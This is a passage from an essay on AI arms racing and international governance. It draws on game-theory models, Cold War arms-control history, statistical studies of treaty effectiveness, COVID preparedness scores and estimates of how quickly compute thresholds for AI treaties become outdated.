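In these models, more capable AI can raise, lower or leave unchanged the trust that restraint requires. That trust is *g*/*c*, the gain from racing divided by the shared danger, so it would stay the same if better AI doubled both. It rises if decision-makers think the gain is growing faster than the danger, and falls if they think the danger is growing faster. Medicines and economic growth that spread quickly to other countries raise *B* and make racing less attractive, while new weapons that only the leader can use make it more attractive.

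Better monitoring makes restraint easier to sustain in the repeated game. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years before punishment begins, the condition for restraint in the first table becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5. When a country can detect cheating within a year, its rival has to value next year at least 50% as much as this year. If detection takes four years, the minimum rises to 84%. AI that helped analyse satellite images or records of chip use could therefore make cooperation possible between less patient governments.

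But AI may also speed up the research that inspectors are trying to monitor. Suppose a country that secretly races has a 2% chance each month of reaching a decisive breakthrough, and inspectors need three months to notice. The country then has about a 6% chance of succeeding before they notice. If AI makes research four times as fast, the country can do a year's work in those three months, and its chance rises to about 22%. Monitoring therefore has to improve at least as quickly as research to stay equally useful.

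Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might also let countries make binding commitments. In the preventive war example, the stronger state could remove its rival's reason to attack by irrevocably committing to leave the rival with 40. But the rival would have to trust the technology before the balance of power changed.

Time pressure is largely missing from the formal models, whose players work out their best move instantly and without error. Real officials need hours or days to decide, and automated warfare would leave them less time. Rendall and colleagues worry that some governments, particularly weaker states that feel they are losing ground, will respond by letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. Kreps hopes that AI will help leaders predict how a rival will interpret their actions,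 and so prevent misunderstandings. It might, but an adversary could manipulate such a system, and leaders in a crisis may rely on it too heavily.

Progress that makes precautions less of a delay helps in both kinds of game, because developers then gain less speed by skipping them. In every version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk falls when cutting corners matters less. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share ways of making AI do what people intend. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share AI safety methods without waiting for a treaty, although some of them also make AI more useful and would help a rival go faster.

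## How rivals governed dangerous technologies in the past

Governments that distrusted each other have agreed several times to limit a dangerous technology, once less than a year after nearly going to war. A superpower has also signed such an agreement and secretly broken it on a huge scale. These cases show how often real governments have met the models' conditions for restraint, chiefly a shared danger and a way to detect cheating.

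### Nuclear weapons

During the Second World War, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could protect against the arms race that would follow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

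In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. This would have made cheating easy to recognise, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would have been illegal whatever its purpose. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto.

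The two sides disagreed about who should move first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then discussing how to verify the ban. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while its rival was still armed, whereas under Gromyko's proposal the United States would disarm before anyone could inspect. Neither government changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could veto it in the Security Council.

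Changing the order of the plan's steps would probably not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he endorsed international inspection that autumn, shortly after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Public support for AI inspections would therefore be weak evidence that a government wants a deal. China would also have reason to distrust an American offer to share control of AI if the United States stayed ahead until the last stage.

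The United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreements on nuclear risk only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy had put the chance of war at "between one in three and even", as Stigler (2016) recounts in *The Danger of False Peril*. Eight months after the crisis, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, a telegraph link between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and in 1962 both sides included better communications in their drafts for general disarmament, but the Soviet Union had tied this measure to the rest of its disarmament programme. After the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The hotline required neither side to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. The United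 States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements. Rivals could set up a similar link for AI accidents without trusting each other much.

The partial test ban of August 1963 took more than eight years to negotiate. The main obstacle was underground tests, which were hard to verify without inspecting the site. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. Negotiators finally left underground tests out of the treaty and reached agreement after 12 days of talks in Moscow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect an explosion from a distance.

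The Limited Test Ban Treaty dealt with a harm that people could see, since radioactive fallout had turned up in American wheat and milk. It did not stop the arms race. Underground testing continued for three more decades, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* points out. Governments could take the same approach to AI and begin with what outsiders can observe, such as the products companies release. But a developer might lose control of a system, or use it to speed up secret research, before releasing anything. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can observe could miss most of the danger.

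Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the other members renounced such weapons, accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the treaty during the Vietnam War because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. American security guarantees and the difficulty of making bomb material also helped keep the number down. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991.

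The United States and China might find a similar bargain attractive, because both would lose if terrorists or unstable governments obtained dangerous AI. However, a country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Companies in both countries also publish some of their models. The two governments would have to stop them from publishing dangerous ones, which may be harder than restraining a third country.

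The INF Treaty of 1987 went furthest in allowing rivals to inspect each other. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Within three years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, the American envoy Stephen Steiner recalled in *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Each side kept inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants, the Soviets in Utah and the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia. Over 13 years the United States carried out 540 inspections, and the other parties 311.

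Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Worsening relations also contributed to the treaty's collapse, so continued inspections might not have prevented it. Inspection had been practical because missiles are large, come from known factories, and cannot be restored once destroyed. In AI, only the chips and data centres resemble missiles. Deleting a model in front of an inspector would prove little if another copy existed.

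### The treaty without inspections

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

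At the end of 1971, just before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The work took place at 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments obtained decisive evidence only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. British and American officials then pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed.

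Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the responsible officers in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, then obstructed the talks on how to conduct them until the talks ended in 1996. The United States also hindered verification by rejecting a draft protocol in 2001. The convention still has no formal inspection system.

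Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies six factors behind the decision to expand the programme. The Soviet Union already had a weapons programme, its pharmaceutical industry provided cover, and its armed forces wanted any new technology that the West was developing. Military planners thought the weapons might be decisive in a war, and the government had a good chance of keeping them secret. Leading biologists also won funding for genetic engineering by warning that the United States was using it to make weapons.

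Suspicion made that warning plausible. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats, according to Zilinskas, and for a time American agencies fed it false reports that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme with Zilinskas, interviewed former officials and concluded that the false reports did not affect the decision.

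The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying of these precedents for AI. Biology and AI both have large civilian industries that could hide military work, and scientists in both fields can gain funding by warning that a rival is ahead. The main difference is that training the most capable AI models is harder to hide, because it takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in ordinary-looking equipment. AI's advantage here shrinks as better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

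### Ozone and smallpox

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined.

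The Montreal Protocol began with the modest goal of halving CFC consumption by the end of the century, but its members could tighten it as they learned more. A two-thirds majority could speed up cuts to substances already covered, and the change bound every member without new ratification. By 1990 the members had agreed to phase out CFCs entirely. They also barred CFC trade with countries outside the protocol and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991. Every UN member state now belongs, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

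Substitutes made it much easier to limit CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986 and could sell the replacements. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. In a few areas they could give up something less valuable, such as training models on detailed information about dangerous viruses. The voting rule would be easier to copy. An AI treaty with fixed technical limits could be out of date before it came into force. Governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance how to revise the limits. But a government that fears being outvoted on national security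 may refuse to join.

The effort to eradicate smallpox began in 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Assembly. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that the World Health Organization (WHO) started in 1967, and the United States supplied money and many of the experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, a few months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

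Neither superpower had to worry that fewer smallpox cases would give the other an advantage. Progress was easy to check because the disease leaves a distinctive rash, and the virus had no animal hosts to survive in. The closest equivalent in AI is probably defence against criminals and terrorists who misuse it, since both countries benefit when either stops an attack.

The campaign also shows that such cooperation reveals little about a government's other plans. Zilinskas lists the smallpox virus among the agents that the Soviet Union turned into weapons. Soviet military scientists were preparing to spread the disease while Soviet vaccine was helping to eliminate it. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. Joint work on AI misuse would be worthwhile in itself, but neither government could treat it as proof of the other's restraint.

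### Rules made after disasters

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to report accidents whose radiation might cross a border and another on emergency assistance. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on reporting in 1985.

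The new duties were limited. Governments could choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A broader convention on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

Banking rules followed a similar course after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Russia had fought a war with Georgia the month before, yet Russia, China and the United States all took part in the G20 summit that November, where leaders promised stricter regulation. Central bankers already had a forum, the Basel Committee, founded after bank failures in 1974. Its new standards, published in December 2010, raised the minimum for a bank's highest-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. The committee gave countries until 2019 to phase in the full requirements.

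Some of the caution had worn off by 2018, when the US Congress loosened rules for medium-sized banks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve listed weaker regulation and supervision among the causes in its own review.

These cases support the optimists' claim that accidents can overcome resistance to rules, and Chatham House's warning that the result depends on earlier preparation. After Cuba, Chernobyl and Lehman Brothers, officials built on existing proposals or institutions. An AI accident would probably lead to good rules faster if governments had already agreed on what companies must report, to whom and with what evidence.

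Some accidents produce no such response. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the weapons programme continued for more than a decade. The Soviet government controlled the best evidence of the leak, which it could not do with the fallout from Chernobyl. A company might similarly control the records of an AI accident.

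### The conditions that recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in the successful cases, though no case depended on all of them.

| Case | Visible harm | Few decisive actors | Acceptable substitute | Checkable compliance | Frightened leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | No | Only with intrusive control | Not enough to compromise | No agreement |
| Partial test ban | Yes | Yes | Underground tests | Yes | Yes | Fallout fell, arms race continued |
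| INF Treaty | Partly | Yes | Other missiles | Yes | Partly | Worked for years, later collapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little | Yes | Nuclear weapons | No | No | Soviet Union broke it |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Few producers | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Largely successful |
| Smallpox eradication | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | Successful |
| Rules after Chernobyl and 2008 | Yes | No | Not needed | Partly | Yes | Lasting but limited rules |

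The successes differ from the failures most clearly in whether rivals could verify each other's compliance. Visible harm was not enough to produce a nuclear agreement in 1946, when the destruction of Hiroshima was widely known. Fear mainly affected when governments cooperated, and they cooperated without it when they had to give up little. These few cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot establish how much each condition matters, but they suggest that a ban on military AI would probably fail without verification.

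AI meets these conditions only in part. A few companies in two countries build the most capable models, but others follow closely. AI's worst possible harms have not happened, so leaders know of them mostly from forecasts and demonstrations. No American or Chinese leader has been through an AI emergency comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. Rivals might be able to verify limits on large computing facilities, but they would find it much harder to verify limits on what happens inside them.

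### Cooperation and luck

Rivals have reached agreements despite conflict. The hotline and the test ban followed a crisis more dangerous than any recent one between the United States and China, and the smallpox campaign continued through several wars. But conflict made agreement harder. The test ban came after two frightened leaders had deliberately reduced tensions, the Biological Weapons Convention came during détente, and the INF Treaty depended on Gorbachev's willingness to break with earlier Soviet policy.

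The Baruch Plan failed, but nuclear war did not follow. Many people in the 1940s had expected such a war to come quickly without a ban or international control, according to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023). This gives some reason to think the world may manage without a major agreement that experts consider essential, but how much reason depends on how large a part luck played.

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe someone came close to using nuclear weapons. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow it would use them, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, who thought war might have begun. He had nuclear torpedoes and the authority to use them if two other officers agreed.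 One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders.

On the same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The United States sent two fighters to escort it home. Ground crews had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, and in practice each pilot could have fired them without the president's approval.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw an apparent American missile attack on his screen and treated it as a malfunction. He was right, but Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes that he "did not go by the book".

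Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to disaster. The story of the B-59 rests largely on the recollections of another officer, Vadim Orlov. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Arkhipov objected in his only known public statement about the episode that the published account defamed Soviet commanders. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been prudent and none of the incidents had come very close to disaster. Lewis and colleagues also credit individual judgement, but note that it sometimes meant disobeying procedure and that the incidents they found may be only a fraction of the total.

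This dispute is partly about words. If a disaster was avoided because a sensible person happened to be on duty, one historian may call that prudence and another luck. Tertrais's argument is stronger if armed forces reliably select and train such people and weaker if another officer in the same post would have acted differently, but nobody can test what another officer would have done.

We can learn only a little about how dangerous the 13 incidents were from the fact that none led to nuclear use. If each had carried an independent 5% risk of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.95¹³, or about 51%. With a 1% risk it would have been 88%, and with a 10% risk 25%. The actual outcome is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if the risk was 1% as it is if the risk was 10%. That is some evidence for the lower figure, but not enough to outweigh good prior reasons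 for believing the higher one.

The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias. If one of these crises had become an all-out nuclear war, few historians would be left to study it, so those who write history will always find that past crises stopped short of that, however dangerous they were. The bias is weaker for smaller disasters. Many people would have survived a single nuclear explosion at sea and recorded it, so the absence of such disasters since 1945 is stronger evidence of how carefully people handled the weapons.

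The same bias affects the argument that people learn from accidents. The Cuban missile crisis now looks useful because it led to a hotline and a test ban. But if Kennedy's estimate was right, between a third and a half of such crises would have ended in war, and nobody would cite those as examples of learning. *The unbearable lightness of luck* also argues that past nuclear crises have made people too confident that they can control the next one. Anyone who hopes for an AI warning shot should consider the chance that it turns out to be the catastrophe itself.

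AI also gives governments less time. Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough that the INF Treaty's definition of a banned missile remained useful for decades, but a technical threshold for AI may need revision within a year or two. Arkhipov and Petrov each had at least a few minutes to doubt what they had been told, which an automated response could eliminate.

AI projects also differ from nuclear tests in who owns them. Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop their own nuclear tests by giving an order. An American president who wanted to stop an AI project would have to deal with private companies, their investors and the courts. The rules on CFCs and banking show that governments can regulate private industries across borders, but DuPont, a major CFC maker, had a substitute to sell, and the banks had just needed public money to survive.

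## What statistics show about treaties, preparedness and speed

Studies of many treaties or countries are less likely to mislead than a few famous cases. But governments choose which treaties to join and how much to prepare for disasters, so even with many cases it is hard to separate the effect of a treaty from a government's reasons for joining it.

### Which kinds of treaty work

The broadest study of treaty effects, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2022. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those studies reported their results in enough detail to combine. The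 analysis covered 53 treaties.

The 82 studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration. To compare them, the team converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of their team's research, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The worst result was for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. A trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated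 with one of the largest reductions in child labour.

The team also tested four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight procedures, transparency procedures, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement.

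The result on oversight seems to contradict the historical cases, in which rivals' ability to verify compliance separated most of the successes from the failures. This may be partly because "oversight" covers very different things. Many human rights treaties have a committee that reads governments' reports about themselves, which is far weaker than posting inspectors at a missile factory. The study also left out treaties between only two countries, such as the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the repeated game described earlier, monitoring would also achieve little without punishment.

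An agreement to limit military AI would be a security treaty, and security treaties have a discouraging record. But governments could borrow from trade treaties and give members access to chips or markets that outsiders lack, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The study also found that treaties had larger effects when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. That favours starting with the United States and China over waiting for the whole UN, although the finding comes from comparing treaties that differ in many other ways.

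### Objections about selection and measurement

"No measurable effect" is a weaker finding than "no effect", because a Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. If a treaty reduces some harm by 10% and the standard error is 8 percentage points, Z is 1.25. With the same effect and four times as much data, the standard error would halve and Z would rise to 2.5. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties may have been "insufficiently studied".

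Selection is a more serious problem. Suppose that 80 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons join a treaty against them, 20 that might want them stay out, and half of those 20 build a bomb. The treaty would look effective even if it changed nobody's mind. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why this makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty hard to evaluate. Some members never wanted a bomb, some gave up the idea under pressure, and some joined under one government and regretted it under the next, but all have reason to claim that they never wanted one. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

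The best attempt to address this problem is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any one year, and a member had a 1.14% chance. Their method cannot account for ambitions that governments hid successfully, but hidden ambitions would have to differ quite a lot between members and non-members to reverse the result. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that at least one security treaty has worked.

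Researchers similarly disagreed over whether a monetary commitment that members make to the International Monetary Fund constrained governments or mainly screened out those that would not have complied. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, matched similar countries and still found a substantial effect.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is also hard to evaluate because every UN member except the United States has joined, which leaves almost no outside countries to compare the members with.

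The objection about measurement applies mainly to human rights. Monitoring organisations have raised their standards over the decades and may now criticise conduct they would once have overlooked, so a country can improve while its score stays the same or falls. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, corrected for this and found that countries that ratify human rights treaties respect human rights more, whereas earlier studies had found that they committed more abuse. Some of the evidence against the children's convention came from Amnesty International ratings, the sort of measure Fariss distrusts.

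These objections don't show that the average treaty works, but they do make the pooled result a poor reason to dismiss a particular treaty, especially a small one with real penalties.

### The rise in armed conflict

Governments would have to negotiate any AI treaty in an unusually violent period. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. They included those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. A total of 65 conflicts, including civil wars, involved at least one state, which was also a record. Thirteen of them caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

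These totals are weaker evidence about AI than they look. The United States and China did not fight each other, and we can't tell from a count of conflicts how many agreements those conflicts prevented. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar proposals made in calm and tense periods, including those that were never drafted.

Treaty talks also fail for reasons that have little to do with war. In August 2025, negotiators for a UN treaty on plastics gave up for the second time, after 12 days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. Oil-producing countries had opposed limits on making plastic. An AI treaty would threaten commercial interests at least as large, so peace between the great powers would not guarantee an agreement.

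### What COVID-19 revealed about preparedness scores

When states cannot agree, each depends more on its own preparations. COVID-19 let researchers test whether anyone can measure such preparations in advance. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their readiness for an epidemic and ranked the United States first. The United States then recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country.

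Early studies suggested that preparedness scores were useless for predicting COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index and a similar World Health Organization assessment with deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37, and countries rated as better prepared had reported somewhat more deaths.

Much of this pattern came from how countries counted deaths. For example, if a well-prepared country has 800 COVID-19 deaths per million and records 95% of them, while a badly prepared one has 1,500 and records 40%, their official figures will be 760 and 600, and the badly prepared one will appear to have done better. Better-prepared countries also tended to have older populations, which the virus hit harder, and earlier outbreaks. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared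 worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) concluded that misclassified deaths and these two differences explained most of the puzzle.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected the figures one step at a time while holding national income constant. The table shows the change in a country's death rate, 300 days after its first case, associated with a 10% higher score on the index.

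| Deaths counted | Change in death rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for missing deaths | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

The last result was borderline, but at 100 days the reduction was larger (16%) and clearer. The strongest association was with the part of the WHO assessment that covers detecting outbreaks.

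The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) examines the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55).

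Someone who rated countries on their readiness for AGI could easily make the same mistake. A country that makes companies report AI accidents, and employs people who can recognise them, will seem to have more accidents than a country that does neither. Anyone using accident counts to check the ratings would need to correct for this first.

Better statistics explain only part of the American result, so it is also a separate warning. The index gave credit for laboratories, plans and trained staff, but the first test kits the US health agency sent out in February 2020 were faulty. A government could likewise have an excellent AI institute but nobody with authority who acts on its warnings.

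An AI readiness score would also be much harder to test. Researchers could compare well over a hundred countries that faced the same virus, but only a handful of countries have frontier AI developers, and they may never face the same emergency. Even with COVID-19, the European correlation took more than a year to reverse. A high AI readiness score would be useful as a list of what a government has, but it would be weak evidence of how that government would perform.

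### How long treaties take

Three well-known treaties took between two and seventeen years from the start of talks to become legally binding on their members.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | 11 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | 43 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
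| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | 65 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The Montreal talks built on a framework convention that governments had begun to negotiate in 1982. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the table uses the date of the first American draft, but Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) describes the negotiations as lasting through the 1960s. The table also makes treaties in general look better than they should, because it includes only talks that succeeded.

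Ratification alone can take years. Governments adopted a protocol on the illicit tobacco trade in 2012, but it came into force only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. However, governments choose how many ratifications a treaty requires, and the fastest of the three treaties required the fewest.

Signing may also be a better point to measure than entry into force, because Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing. They suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, though governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change course. Either way, the delay that matters could be much shorter than the table's totals, at nine months for the Montreal Protocol and just under three years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

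### How fast AI improves

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration coming around April 2024. In September 2026, the group put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

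The method behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It gives every model a capability *C* and every test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal and more as *C* rises above *D*. Because different tests share some of the same models, the method can place all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test. The best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, they would improve by more than four times that much between the start of talks and the entry into force of a treaty as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

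Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly better methods reduce training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their equation is

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year and that *k* was about 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

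Suppose that governments open talks on a treaty covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that some American rules have used, and that the treaty takes effect three years later. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, developers could by then match a model at the threshold with 6³ = 216 times fewer operations, or about 4.6 × 10²³. The fixed threshold would therefore already be too high to cover some models as capable as the ones that had worried the negotiators.

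The figure of 216 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues took *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and their range for the yearly gain runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of anywhere from 1 to 125,000.

The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a very large one. If many real methods behave like this, a small group with few chips would get much less than the full 216-fold saving.

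Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the threshold may already be too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the newest and largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, a treaty with this threshold would have missed several models at or near the frontier in 2026.

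Progress may also have accelerated since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The evidence for this acceleration is less than a year of data from one company, measured on the company's own computer code, but it is a reason not to assume that a threshold based on the average of past years would last.

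### Whether rules can keep up

Governments could reduce this problem with a revision procedure like the Montreal Protocol's. If the yearly gain is sixfold, a threshold revised once a year would be off by a factor of up to six just before each revision. Revising it every three months would reduce that factor to about 1.6.

Lowering the threshold keeps it tied to the same capability but brings many more projects under the treaty. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. If governments lowered the limit to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, inspectors would have to watch for training runs not much larger than GPT-3's, and many companies and some universities could afford runs of that size. An adjustable threshold would therefore give governments some years of useful control, but negotiators should not expect it to work indefinitely.

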